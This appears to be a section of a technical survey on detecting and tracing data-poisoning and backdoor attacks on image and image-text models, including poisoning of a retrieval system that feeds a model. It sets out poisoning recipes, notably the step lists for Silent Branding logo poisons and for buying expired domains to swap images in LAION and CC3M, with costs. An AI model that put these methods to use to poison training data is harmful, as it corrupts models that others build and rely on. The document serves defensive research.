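Most of DISC21's edits are obvious when the two images are side by side. A poison with a faint perturbation is much closer to its base than a picture with a new background and a line of text across it is to its original, so these scores probably understate how often a matcher would find the base. They probably overstate how often it would find the donor of a small patch. Even the winning system of 2021 missed about half of the originals when 6–12% of the picture remained, and a small trigger may contain far less of its donor than that.

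DISC21 also doesn't test whether a matcher can find two sources for one image. When an editor combined two pictures, Douze and colleagues kept one of them out of the reference set. A matcher can therefore get a perfect score on a collage after finding only one source, whereas an investigator may need the sources of both the background and the pasted object. Each reference image also has at most one copy among the queries, and the reference images are unedited. In a web crawl, the base image of a poisoned sample may exist in hundreds of slightly different versions, and DISC21 doesn't test whether a matcher can pick out the one the attacker used.

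DISC21 and NDEC also have no labels for harm. A matcher scores the same for tracing a photograph with an added emoji as it would for tracing a poisoned sample, and it loses points for linking a distractor to anything, whatever the distractor contains.

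## Tests on planted poisons

Researchers who test a defence usually make the poisons themselves and mix them into a clean dataset, so they know which samples a method should find. They also have the base images they made the poisons from. They could hide those bases among millions of other images, search for the images most similar to each poison, and count how often the right base comes first. No published study appears to report such a measurement. The tests described here measure the share of poisons that a method detects, which is only indirect evidence of how well anyone could trace a poison to its source.

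*Poison as a Cure* (2019) comes closest to tracing poisons to their source. In the backdoor attacks it covers, the attacker adds a trigger to images of one class and relabels them as another, and the method identifies the original class. For each candidate class, it computes how changing each pixel would move the model's output toward that class. If the candidate is the original class, the effect should be concentrated on the trigger, because altering the trigger alone would restore the original output. The signal was strongest for the right class in all 18 experiments. In CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size, knowing the class would cut the search for the original image from 50,000 images to 5,000 and reduce the expected number of false matches tenfold, but it would not show which of the 5,000 the attacker used.

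### Poisons that stay close to their originals

A recent attack on image generators would be well suited to a test of source recovery. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, insert a company's logo into existing pictures. A generator trained on these pictures learns to add the logo to its own output, even when the user's prompt doesn't mention it. The attack makes each poison as follows:

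1. Train an image generator on a few pictures of the logo until it can draw it.
2. Have the generator alter the original image slightly, again and again, until a logo appears in a place that suits the picture.
3. Locate the logo with an object detector and mark the area around it.
4. Return to the original image, redraw only the marked area in the picture's own style, and sharpen the details.

The caption stays the same, and most of the picture should change very little. If the logo is small, a whole-image search should therefore find the original easily, and subtracting the original from the altered copy should reveal the logo. Jang and colleagues define the poisoned dataset as the original dataset plus the altered copies, so it would contain both each poisoned image and its source, with identical captions. In their prose description, however, the attacker adds the logo to some of the dataset's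 own images. If the altered versions replace the originals, the investigator needs an earlier release of the dataset to find the sources.

Other copies of the logo may be harder to find, because the logo takes on the colours and style of each picture. Jang and colleagues had to give their own detector several restyled versions of the logo for comparison. They use the detector to build the poisons and to check whether the trained model draws the logo, so this doesn't test whether the originals can be recovered.

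### Filtering by the labels of neighbours

Most tests with planted poisons measure whether a filter can remove them before training. An early example is *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019). For each training image, the filter finds the $k$ others with the closest embeddings and removes the image if its label isn't the most common one among them.

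The vote exploits the fact that feature-collision attacks give a poison an embedding close to the target's. Suppose an attacker alters pictures of frogs so that the model mistakes one aeroplane for a frog. The poisons keep the label "frog", but most of their neighbours are aeroplanes. The poisons are also neighbours of each other, so $k$ has to be large enough for the aeroplanes to outvote them. Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ to more than twice the number of poisons. With 50 poisons and $k = 101$, a poison has at most 49 other poisons among its neighbours, which leaves at least 52 other images. If those are aeroplanes, they form a majority.

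Peri and colleagues made 16 sets of 50 feature-collision poisons from CIFAR-10 images. With $k = 5{,}000$, the Deep k-NN filter removed 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images, and every attack failed. A simpler filter, which removed the 1% of images farthest from the centre of their class, caught only 395 poisons. Deep k-NN also removed nearly all the poisons in an attack that surrounds the target with five of them, but it discarded 4.3% of the clean images. These tests measured only whether the filters detected poisons. The label that wins the vote suggests the target's class, but the vote doesn't identify the image the attacker started from.

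Deep k-NN did much worse in later tests. Han and colleagues ran it with the same $k$ on versions of CIFAR-10 that each contained 500 poisons, and compared it with their own method, SAGE. The table gives averages over 20 poisoned datasets. The limit is the largest change to any colour value, and the success rates are the share of attacks that worked.

| Attack | Limit | Success with no filter | Success after Deep k-NN | Poisons found by Deep k-NN | Poisons found by SAGE |
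|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8 | 15% | 0% | 34 | 490 |
| Feature collision | 16 | 25% | 10% | 85 | 497 |
| Feature collision | 22 | 35% | 10% | 115 | 496 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 8 | 100% | 20% | 65 | 500 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 16 | 100% | 0% | 176 | 496 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 22 | 95% | 10% | 219 | 500 |
| Gradient matching | 8 | 75% | 10% | 19 | 482 |
| Gradient matching | 16 | 95% | 10% | 39 | 480 |
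| Gradient matching | 22 | 100% | 5% | 56 | 496 |

The two studies probably disagree because they tested different poisons. Peri and colleagues counted only sets of poisons that had succeeded against an unprotected model, so those poisons' embeddings had probably moved close to the target's. Han and colleagues included failed attacks, and their limits on colour changes may have kept many poisons among images of their own class, where the neighbours' vote matches the poisons' labels. This would explain why Deep k-NN found more poisons as the limit rose. It did worst against gradient matching, which doesn't try to move the poisons' embeddings toward the target's.

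The table also shows that a filter can stop an attack without finding most of the poisons. At a limit of 16, Deep k-NN found about a third of the Bullseye Polytope poisons and still prevented every attack. Han and colleagues also tested a filter called EPIC. In the gradient-matching test at the same limit, it removed about 20,000 of the 50,000 images but only 60 of the 500 poisons, while removing that many images at random would have caught about 200. The attack's success rate still fell from 95% to 5%. A low success rate after filtering is therefore weak evidence that the filter found the poisons, and recall is a better measure for an investigator who wants to find all of them.

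### Filtering with a few verified examples

SAGE does better because it starts with more information. An expert first verifies a small set of training images, some clean and some poisoned. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, the set has two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons, 22 images in all. For every other training image $i$, SAGE computes

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j} \exp(\tau s_{ij})\, g_j}{\sum_{j} \exp(\tau s_{ij})},$$

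where $j$ runs over the verified images, $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, and $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a clean image. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the closest images dominate. The result is a weighted share of poisons, and SAGE removes the image if the share is at least 0.5.

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both verified poisons, 0.7 to the two clean images of its own class and 0.2 to the other 18 images. With $\tau = 13$, each poison gets a weight of about 32,900, each clean image of the same class about 9,000, and each of the others about 13. The poisons' share of the total weight is 0.78, so SAGE removes the image. With $\tau = 3.5$, the 18 distant images count for much more, the share falls to 0.36, and the image stays. SAGE sets $\tau$ automatically during training, and Han and colleagues report values near both 13 and 3.5 for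 what appear to be the same settings. Anyone reproducing their results would need to know which value they used.

The embedding network trains on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, using the same formula but with class labels instead of poison labels, so it learns to place images of the same class close together. This helps explain why SAGE needs clean examples from every class. Without a verified clean image of a truck, an ordinary truck image may have no clean image close to it. When Han and colleagues picked the clean examples at random instead of taking equal numbers from each class, SAGE removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200.

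SAGE was tested against seven clean-label attacks. Three have no trigger, and against these SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 in every setting. It discarded less than 2% of the training data, although 35% to 51% of the images it removed were clean. No feature-collision or Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded afterwards, and at most 5% of gradient-matching attacks did.

SAGE did less well against the four backdoor attacks. The success rate of Wicked-Blended, measured as the share of images carrying the trigger that the model misclassified, fell only from 94% to 46%. The success rates of the other three fell from around 90% to between 13% and 34%. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons, but this still reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

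All these results depend on an expert having already confirmed some poisons. Han and colleagues cite the finding that professional inspectors missed over 86% of clean-label poisons. Poisons make up 1% of the images in the CIFAR-10 tests, so an inspector who catches 14% of them would have to examine, on average, about 1,430 randomly chosen images to find even two.

Inspectors may also approve a poison as clean. If the attacked class has 5,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, and inspectors miss 86% of the poisons, then 430 of the 4,930 images they approve are poisons. There is then about a one in six chance that at least one of the two "clean" examples from that class is a poison. Han and colleagues did not test how much such a mistake would harm SAGE.

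Source matching could help here by giving the expert an older version to compare with a suspect image. SAGE could then look for similar poisons across the dataset, which takes about four minutes for 50,000 images. SAGE can't find the base images itself, because it compares images only with the verified set. It also may not work against an attacker who deliberately makes the poisons unlike each other, a strategy that Han and colleagues describe but did not test.

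### Removing exact duplicates

*Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan et al., 2025) tests a much simpler filter on a retrieval database. When a user asks a question about a picture, the system looks up similar image-text pairs in the database and passes them to a model, which uses them to answer. The attacker adds five pairs for each question, and the larger of the two databases has over 480,000 pairs. No model trains on these pairs, so the results don't directly show what duplicate removal would do to a training set.

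The filter computes a SHA-256 hash of every image and removes pairs whose images are identical. In the dirty-label attack, all five pairs combine the picture from the user's question with a misleading text. The filter left only one of these pairs, and the share of questions to which the model gave the attacker's answer fell from 98% to 54% on the larger database and from 96% to 78% on the other. In the clean-label attack, the attacker generates images that fit the misleading text and perturbs them. No two files are identical, so the filter changed nothing, and the attack still succeeded 94% and 88% of the time on the two databases.

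The filter caught poisons that were copies of each other, but Liu and colleagues did not use it to look for sources. In the dirty-label attack, a hash could also reveal where the poisons came from, because the source of each malicious image is the picture in the user's question. If the model gives a wrong answer, an investigator can hash that picture and find all five poisoned pairs, provided the attacker used exactly the same file. The search could also return unpoisoned pairs that use the same popular photograph, so someone would still have to read the texts.

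### Looking for repeated text

Attackers may also repeat the same words in otherwise different samples. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for this in training data of images paired with texts. Its filter first finds the images closest to a given image and compares its text with theirs. It also measures how common each short phrase is in the whole dataset, and whether removing a phrase makes the text more like the others.

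Suppose the pictures closest to a photograph of a red car have captions about cars. The photograph's caption also contains a phrase that the attacker has added to hundreds of samples. The caption's average similarity to the captions of the closest pictures is 0.45. If deleting the phrase raises the similarity to 0.70, the filter records a gain of 0.25. A common phrase such as "a photo of" would score high for frequency, but deleting it would barely change the similarity. TraceGuard combines six such measures into several rankings and looks for samples near the top of more than one. It also uses the rankings to estimate how many samples to remove.

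In 19 tests, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean samples. In 13 of those tests, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time afterward. At the average rates, filtering a dataset of 100,000 samples that included 1,000 poisons would remove 984 poisons and 5,346 clean samples, so only about 16% of the removed samples would be poisons. Li, Xiao and colleagues also found that the filter removed clean samples from datasets with no poisons, and that it could fail against attackers who knew how it worked.

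TraceGuard is another test of detection. A repeated phrase can link the poisons to each other, but it doesn't identify the captions or pictures that the attacker altered. It could still help an investigator who has found one poison find others, since the phrase may be easier to search for than a small change to an image.

### Tracing a wrong answer to a group of samples

The filters above look for poisons before anything has gone wrong. Poison Forensics, the method of Shan and colleagues, works back from a misclassified input. It splits the training data into groups and rules out the clean ones instead of scoring samples one by one, because a single poison often has little effect without many others.

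The method first estimates how the model's parameters would change if it forgot each sample. To do this, it calculates which changes to the final layer would make the model give every class the same probability for that sample. Samples that would change the model in similar ways go into the same group. The method then repeats two steps:

1. Divide the remaining samples into two groups.
2. Make a copy of the model forget one group by training it to give equal probabilities for that group while keeping its answers for the rest. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model, set the group aside as innocent.

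The procedure stops when it can't divide or reduce the remaining samples. The test in step 2 works because clean data usually makes the model less likely to give the attacker's answer. Shan and colleagues measure the model's confidence in that answer by the loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to it. In a test with BadNets on CIFAR-10, the original loss was 0.09, or a probability of about 91%. Forgetting a group of clean samples lowered the loss to 0.02, or about 98%. Forgetting a group of poisons raised it to 6.91, or about 0.1%.

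Clean-label poisons were harder to separate. The method needed an average of 10.7 rounds for Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.2 for BadNets. Precision was still at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8% across tests on images and malware. When Shan and colleagues adapted Deep k-NN to the same Bullseye Polytope task, its precision was 36% and its recall 74%.

The few poisons that the method missed seem to have contributed little to the attack. In one test that used a pair of real eyeglasses as the trigger, the method missed about 3% of the poisoned photographs. Removing those photographs and retraining lowered the attack's success rate by only 0.08%, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen poisons lowered it by 1.02%. Missing them is acceptable for explaining a failure, but someone who wants a complete list of the attacker's uploads would still need them. Copy detection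 might find some of them if they share a source with the poisons already found.

Shan and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by moving poisons closer to clean samples in the space it uses for grouping. This usually weakened the attack before it weakened the tracing. Against a face-recognition model, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28% while the tracing's precision stayed at 96%. The method needs the full training data, the model and an example of the failure, and it assumes no more than half of the training samples are poisons.

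One alternative that Shan and colleagues tested resembles a search for a known patch. They used Neural Cleanse to reconstruct a trigger from the model, then looked for training images that produced similar activity inside the network. For backdoors with digital patches, this had a precision of 91–99% and a recall of about 97%. It found nothing when the trigger was a pair of eyeglasses or a set of features in a malware file, because Neural Cleanse couldn't reconstruct those triggers.

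All of these tests trace only as far as the poisoned samples. Shan and colleagues suggest using logs or other records to identify who supplied them, but don't test whether anyone could find the base images.

### Ranking samples by influence

An investigator can also score each training sample separately. Shan and colleagues tried a standard approximation called the influence function, but its precision and recall were below 69% for BadNets on CIFAR-10. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, it hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses a better approximation, EK-FAC, to look for samples that contribute unusually strongly to a poisoned model's wrong predictions.

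Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found one reason many influence scores miss poisons. These scores depend on gradients, which describe how to change the model's parameters to reduce its loss on a sample. A model often learns poisons quickly and then has almost no loss on them, so their gradients become tiny. The scores then rank clean samples that still have high loss above the poisons.

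Their method, GAS, compares only the directions of the gradients:

$$\mathrm{GAS}(i) = \sum_t \frac{\eta_t}{b}\, \frac{g_i^{(t)} \cdot g^{(t)}}{\|g_i^{(t)}\|\,\|g^{(t)}\|} .$$

Here $g_i^{(t)}$ is the gradient for training sample $i$ at a saved stage $t$ of training, and $g^{(t)}$ is the gradient for the misclassified input, computed with the model's wrong answer as its label. The learning rate $\eta_t$ and batch size $b$ weight the stages. Suppose that at one stage the misclassified input's gradient has length 1, a poison's gradient has length 0.01 and a cosine similarity of 0.95 to it, and a difficult clean sample's gradient has length 2 and a similarity of 0.05. Multiplying length by similarity gives 0.0095 for the poison and 0.1 for the clean sample, so an ordinary score ranks the clean sample first. GAS uses only the similarities, 0.95 and 0.05, so it ranks the poison first.

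Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated the problem with a deliberately easy test. They trained a model on 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". The model then classified every new zero as an aeroplane, which it would not have learned from the photographs alone. But none of the existing scores consistently ranked the training zeros among the five most influential samples. Ignoring gradient length corrected this and raised average precision by a factor of up to 25.

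They then tested GAS on published attacks on speech, images and text. It ranked the poisons almost perfectly in the speech and text tests, and found most of them in the two image tests. The text test had only 50 poisons among more than 67,000 clean samples from film reviews.

In that test, the attacker made the poisons by replacing words step by step, which can make the original text hard to find. A ten-word sentence has eight three-word shingles. If the attacker replaces the fourth and seventh words, only two shingles stay the same, and the Jaccard similarity to the original is 2/14, or 0.14. A MinHash search with the usual settings would almost certainly miss the source, even if GAS had ranked the poison first. Hammoudeh and Lowd measure only whether GAS finds the poisons.

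GAS can also help when nobody knows which inputs the attacker targeted. The influence scores of clean training samples roughly follow a bell curve for an ordinary input, while the poisons form a small group far above the rest for a targeted one. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore calculate scores for many inputs and pick out those with an unusual number of very influential samples. They can then remove those samples and retrain until the model no longer gives the attacker's answer.

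### Using distance instead of influence

Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues (2026), in *PIFC-CLD*, propose a way to work back from a misclassified image that requires less computation and doesn't need gradients or retraining. They take the training images whose label matches the model's wrong answer and divide their embeddings into two clusters. They then measure the distance from the misclassified image to the centre of each cluster and label one cluster as poisoned.

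The paper gives contradictory rules for choosing which cluster to treat as poisoned. The introduction and one of the equations use the cluster nearer the target, which makes sense for Bullseye Polytope because that attack places poisons around the target. The pseudocode and the section on thresholds use the farther one, although the paper also argues in that section that poisons lie close to the target. If the clustering separated 500 poisons perfectly from 4,500 clean images and the poisons were nearer, the first rule would find every poison and the second would remove only clean images.

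Abomakhleb and colleagues report a precision of 99% and a recall of 95% on CIFAR-10, but they don't make clear which rule produced these figures. They tested only Bullseye Polytope, at poisoning rates of 10% and 20%. The poisoned model's overall accuracy was about 37%, which is surprisingly low for an attack meant to affect a single image. In Han and colleagues' tests, models poisoned with Bullseye Polytope kept an accuracy of about 95%. The result therefore needs replication, ideally with code that specifies which rule to use.

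Even the nearer-cluster rule measures only how close training images are to the target. It should work if the attack depends on closeness in the network's embeddings, but it could fail against gradient matching. Like the influence methods, it detects poisons but doesn't look for their base images.

### Why the most influential sample need not be the source

Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify a particular picture of a dog as a bird. The attacker makes 50 poisons from 50 bird photographs, including one of a sparrow and one of an owl. An investigator has found the sparrow poison and wants to know what it was made from. The table gives invented scores for three other images.

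| Image | Similarity to the sparrow poison | Influence on the dog's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Original sparrow photograph | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Owl poison | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Original owl photograph | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The owl poison is by far the most influential of the three, but the sparrow poison contains nothing from it. The sparrow poison's source is the original sparrow photograph, which has almost no effect on how the model classifies the dog. If the attacker replaced that photograph with the poison, the photograph has no influence because the model never trained on it. A copy search of an older dataset could still find the photograph.

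Influential samples aren't necessarily poisons either. In another experiment, Hammoudeh and Lowd took ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and removed the clean training images with the most influence on each one. Models trained without those images misclassified the pictures more often than models trained without randomly chosen images. A high score means that a sample probably affected the answer, whether or not the sample is a poison.

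Investigators could get more from the two methods by using one after the other. For example, a method like Poison Forensics might flag 51 samples, 50 of which are poisons. If the matcher makes one false match per billion comparisons, searching a collection of 100 million images for copies of those 51 would produce about five false matches. If the collection contains all 50 bases and the matcher finds 95% of them, the search would also find 47 or 48 bases. The 95% is an assumption, but a test with planted poisons could measure the actual rate.

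## What changes in real web datasets look like

Researchers who plant poisons know which images they altered and why. An investigator examining a real web dataset may find only that an image has changed or that it closely resembles another. Either finding is less suspicious if people often change or copy images for ordinary reasons.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described a cheap way to poison datasets that consist of web addresses. They then searched two of these datasets for signs that someone had already used this method.

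### Replacing images through an expired domain

Each entry in such a dataset pairs an image's URL with a caption or label. The maintainers publish the list without the images because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. Anyone training on the dataset has to download the images, perhaps years after the maintainers last saw them.

Nobody owns a domain name permanently. The holder pays for a lease, and if the payments stop, anyone else can register the name and decide what its server returns. An attack would go as follows:

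1. Find domains on the list that have expired and are for sale.
2. Buy the ones that host the most images per dollar, or images with useful captions.
3. Put poisoned images at the old addresses.
4. Wait for people to download the dataset.

The attacker can't change the captions, which are part of the published list, so they need entries whose captions already name the class they want. Carlini and colleagues simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model assign a chosen picture to the wrong class 60% of the time. A second attack, meant to make an image generator's safety filter classify a chosen picture as explicit, worked more than 90% of the time.

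In August 2022, expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M and 1.04% of those in CC3M, a 2018 list of 3.3 million images. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, cost at most $60 a year. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains, which cost less than $1,000 in total.

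Carlini and colleagues also bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted at least 29 downloads of CC3M a month and 10 of LAION-400M, so an attacker serving poisoned images from those domains would have reached many people downloading the datasets.

### The search for real attacks

After an attack of this kind, the domain has a new owner and its images have changed since the dataset's release. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains with both changes. To check ownership, they read the date of last purchase in each domain's registration record.

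Researchers can check for changed images with exact hashes or with a perceptual comparison of CLIP embeddings. Exact hashes also flag harmless changes, and the perceptual comparison can miss a poison that an attacker has designed to resemble the original.

For CC3M they had the original images, so they could use both perceptual comparison and exact hashes. They checked every domain that hosted more than ten images. The perceptual comparison flagged one domain, which now belonged to a domain squatter (someone who buys up lapsed names) and returned an advertisement for every image request. Exact hashes flagged two more domains, which still had their original owners. These domains seemed to have changed hands because their registrations had lapsed for a time, and their hashes differed because the images had been re-encoded.

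None of the three was an attack, but the squatter had done much of what an attacker would do, presumably without meaning to. Anyone who downloaded CC3M at that point could have trained a model on advertisements paired with unrelated captions.

Nobody had saved the original LAION-400M images, only their CLIP embeddings, so Carlini and colleagues compared these with the embeddings of images they downloaded in April and August 2022. They counted an image as changed if the cosine similarity was below 0.99. 175 million images had changed by April and 183 million by August, about 43% and 45% of the dataset. Of the 5.6 million domains, 4.1 million hosted at least one changed image in April and 4.2 million in August.

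There were too many domains to check by hand, so the manual review covered a sample of a few thousand, including the 700 with the most changed images. Many of the sampled domains still belonged to their original owners or were up for sale, and none looked malicious.

The count of changed images probably overstates how many had new content. The 0.99 cutoff is strict, and resizing or recompression may be enough to make an image count as changed. The timing also suggests an overcount. After the November 2021 release version, 175 million images appeared to change in the first five months and only 8 million more in the next four. Gradual changes to websites would be unlikely to produce this pattern, but it could arise if the later downloads were processed slightly differently from the originals.

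### What a sample of domains can miss

Suppose that 3,000 of the sampled domains were a random selection from the 4.2 million with changed images. If a share $m$ of those 4.2 million were malicious, the chance of finding none in the sample would be

$$(1-m)^{3000}.$$

This is about 5% when $m$ is 0.1%. The sample is therefore good evidence that fewer than one in a thousand of the changed domains were malicious, but one in a thousand would still be 4,200 domains. If an attacker had owned ten domains, the chance that the sample included any of them would have been less than 1%.

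Checking the 700 domains with the most changed images helps against an attacker who has taken over a very large site. But the simulated attack needed only 1,000 images, which an attacker could spread over ten domains, 100 on each. The average changed domain had about 44 changed images, so those domains would hardly stand out.

Some attacks don't fit the signature. An attacker who breaks into a website can replace its images without becoming the owner. An attacker who buys a domain before the maintainers first visit it can supply poisoned images from the start, so the images never change. A faint perturbation might also leave the CLIP similarity above 0.99. The search is therefore evidence about only one kind of attack on two datasets up to 2022. The evidence is stronger for CC3M, where the search covered every domain with more than ten images.

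### How many images still match their original hash

Carlini and colleagues also measured how many images would survive a rule that accepts only exact copies. They compared the files from the first download of CC3M, in 2018, with those at the same addresses in 2023:

| | Images | Share of the original dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online | 2.9 million | 88% |
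| Online with the original hash | 1.1 million | 33% |
| Online with a different hash | 1.8 million | 55% |

A downloader that rejected every changed file would lose 62% of the images still online. It would also block this attack completely, as long as someone had recorded the hashes before the attacker took over.

The same rule is a very poor way to identify poisons. If an attacker had replaced 330 images, or 0.01% of CC3M, they would be among 1.8 million changed files, and only about one flagged file in 5,500 would be a poison. Reviewing all the files at ten seconds each would take 5,000 hours. In the search for real attacks, adding the ownership check left three domains to investigate. A changed file is weak evidence of poisoning by itself, but it is worth investigating if the domain changed hands at about the same time.

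A perceptual hash would match many of the recompressed and resized images, but Carlini and colleagues warn that it would not meaningfully prevent the attack, because an attacker can adjust poisoned images until they match the stored hash. A faintly perturbed copy of the original may match even without this adjustment.

An investigator can still use exact matches to rule out replacement for 1.1 million files, although these files could already have been poisoned in 2018.

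### Newer measurements of missing images

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the whole search for changed images on domains with new owners. More recent figures mostly show how many images have disappeared. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports on a download of DataComp, another large list of image addresses. By 3 April 2026, the program had tried 371.8 million addresses and fetched a file from 76.1% of them, while 10.9 million (2.9%) failed because the domain name was unknown.

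Some of those 10.9 million addresses may be on domains that an attacker could buy, but Oh and colleagues didn't check because they were building a dataset and had no reason to. Their figure also isn't directly comparable with the earlier shares of expired domains, since Carlini and colleagues counted a domain as expired only after four failed lookups from two locations over several months. Failed downloads also can't reveal an attack that has already happened, because once an attacker buys a domain and puts images on it, its addresses work again and the downloader counts them as successes.

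### How common copies are in MONET

Investigators who search for near-duplicates within a dataset face a similar problem, because ordinary copies are common. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicates in LAION-5B, or roughly one in eight of its about 5.85 billion images.

The image dataset MONET, from May 2026, gives a more detailed count. Aubin and colleagues started with 2.9 billion image-text pairs from nine sources, including LAION and COYO. After dropping small or unattractive images from the two largest sources, they removed duplicates in three stages:

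| Stage | What counted as a duplicate | Images removed | Images left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each source | Same address, or matching perceptual hash | About 19.7 million | 121.1 million |
| Between sources, after a safety filter | Same address, or matching perceptual hash | 1.94 million | About 116.7 million |
| Across the remaining images | SSCD similarity of at least 0.75 | 5.22 million | 111.5 million |

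Together, the three stages removed about 27 million images, or 19% of the roughly 141 million at the start. Not all of these were altered copies, because the first two stages also removed repeated addresses, where the dataset listed one file twice. Those two stages may also have removed false matches from the perceptual hash.

Aubin and colleagues found no distance threshold for the perceptual hash that separated copies from other images. Some re-encoded copies differed from their originals by four bits, while some unrelated images with the same rough layout differed by only one. Flipped or cropped copies could be as far from their originals as unrelated images were.

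Aubin and colleagues used SSCD to find copies that hashes had missed. They took the cutoff of 0.75 from SSCD's developers, who had found that it gave 90% precision on the DISC21 benchmark. Precision could have been quite different on MONET, so they grouped pairs into similarity bands 0.05 wide and inspected random pairs from each. Above 0.75, they consistently found near-duplicates, with differences such as crops, flips, colour shifts and added watermarks, but also some false matches among charts and quotations that share a template. Below it, they found related but separate pictures, such as different frames from one series. They give no error rate for these checks.

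The SSCD stage removed 5.22 million images, about 4.5% of those that reached it. Suppose that 0.01% of the images that reached it, or about 11,700, had been poisons made from other images in the pool, and that the search had caught them all. They would have made up only about 0.2% of the removed images. Aubin and colleagues wanted a varied dataset and did not look for poisons, so their counts of copies can't be used to estimate how common attacks are.

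Removing duplicates can also destroy evidence. Aubin and colleagues kept one image from each group of matches, the one with the best combination of resolution and aesthetic score. If a group contained a poison and its base, this rule could delete the base and keep the poison. An investigator should therefore search a copy of the data from before duplicate removal, if one still exists.

MONET also gives a count for watermarks, which a search for a repeated trigger can return by mistake. After removing images from known stock-photo sites, Aubin and colleagues removed another 3.36 million of the remaining images (about 3%) because two detectors found a likely watermark.

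### Looking for backdoors in CC3M

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) searched real data for poisoned samples by training a CLIP model on it and looking for images with unusual embeddings. This method doesn't require comparing old and new versions of the data. If a few images share a trigger, CLIP tends to place them close together and far from the other images.

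For each image, the program draws a random batch of 2,048 image-caption pairs and finds the image's 16 nearest neighbours among the batch's embeddings. It then calculates the simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)} .$$

Here $k$ is 16, $N_k(q)$ is the set of neighbours of image $q$, and $d_k$ is the distance from an item to its own 16th-nearest neighbour. Suppose this distance is 40 for a poison and 10 for each of its neighbours. The poison then scores 4, while a clean image with the same $d_k$ as its neighbours scores 1.

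The random batches matter because they separate the poisons from each other. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch that contains one poison has about an 81% chance of containing no others, so the poison's neighbours are nearly all clean and far away. At a rate of 10%, a batch would hold about 205 poisons, which would be each other's neighbours. The method did much worse at that rate until Huang and colleagues raised $k$ to 256.

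Researchers planted poisons in the 2.3 million image-caption pairs of CC3M that they could still download. The triggers included a 16 by 16 pixel patch, a photo filter and a faint overlay of Hello Kitty. When CLIP used a ResNet-50 network to process images, a random poison had at least a 97% chance of scoring higher than a random clean image in every test. Results were much less consistent when CLIP used a vision transformer.

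Even the best results would leave an investigator with many clean images to check. The next table gives SLOF's precision for 2.3 million pairs, calculated from the false positive rates that Huang and colleagues report when it finds 95% of the poisons.

| Network | Attack | Poisons | Clean images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Patch, changed captions | 230 | 0.25%, or about 5,700 | 3.7% |
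| ResNet-50 | Patch, clean-label | 1,610 | 11.2%, or about 258,000 | 0.6% |
| Vision transformer | Patch, changed captions | 2,300 | 22.9%, or about 526,000 | 0.4% |
| Vision transformer | Patch, clean-label | 1,610 | 79.1%, or about 1.8 million | 0.1% |

Low precision matters less to someone who only wants a safe model. Huang and colleagues used a variant of the score called DAO, which also accounts for how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. They removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and retrained a ResNet-50 model from scratch. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero, and the highest remaining success rate across nine tests was 15%. Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. Scoring the whole dataset took about 15 minutes on four graphics processors, not counting the roughly 100 processor-hours needed to train the first model.

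They then ran the method on CC3M without planting anything and looked at the images with the highest scores. Some were the "image no longer available" placeholders that websites return in place of deleted pictures. The list still had the original captions, which no longer matched the images. A search for changed files would also flag these placeholders, but many should be identical, so an investigator could group the changed images by their new content and dismiss a whole group after looking at one example.

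The other finding was a set of similar images, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon", that appeared 798 times. They made up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the share of poisons in the planted patch attack. Huang and colleagues suspected that models had learned the cake as a trigger, so they adapted Neural Cleanse to reconstruct a pattern that would make a model choose this caption. When they added the pattern to ordinary test images, their own model chose the caption 92% of the time. A pattern reconstructed from a public model trained on the related dataset CC12M worked 99% of the time on that model.

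Huang and colleagues call this an unintentional backdoor. As a check, they tried to make patterns for a caption about a great white shark in the same way, and these worked only 45% and 13% of the time. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the cake pattern started from a real picture of the cake and the shark patterns from random pixels. The cake pattern might also work simply because the model recognises the cake in it.

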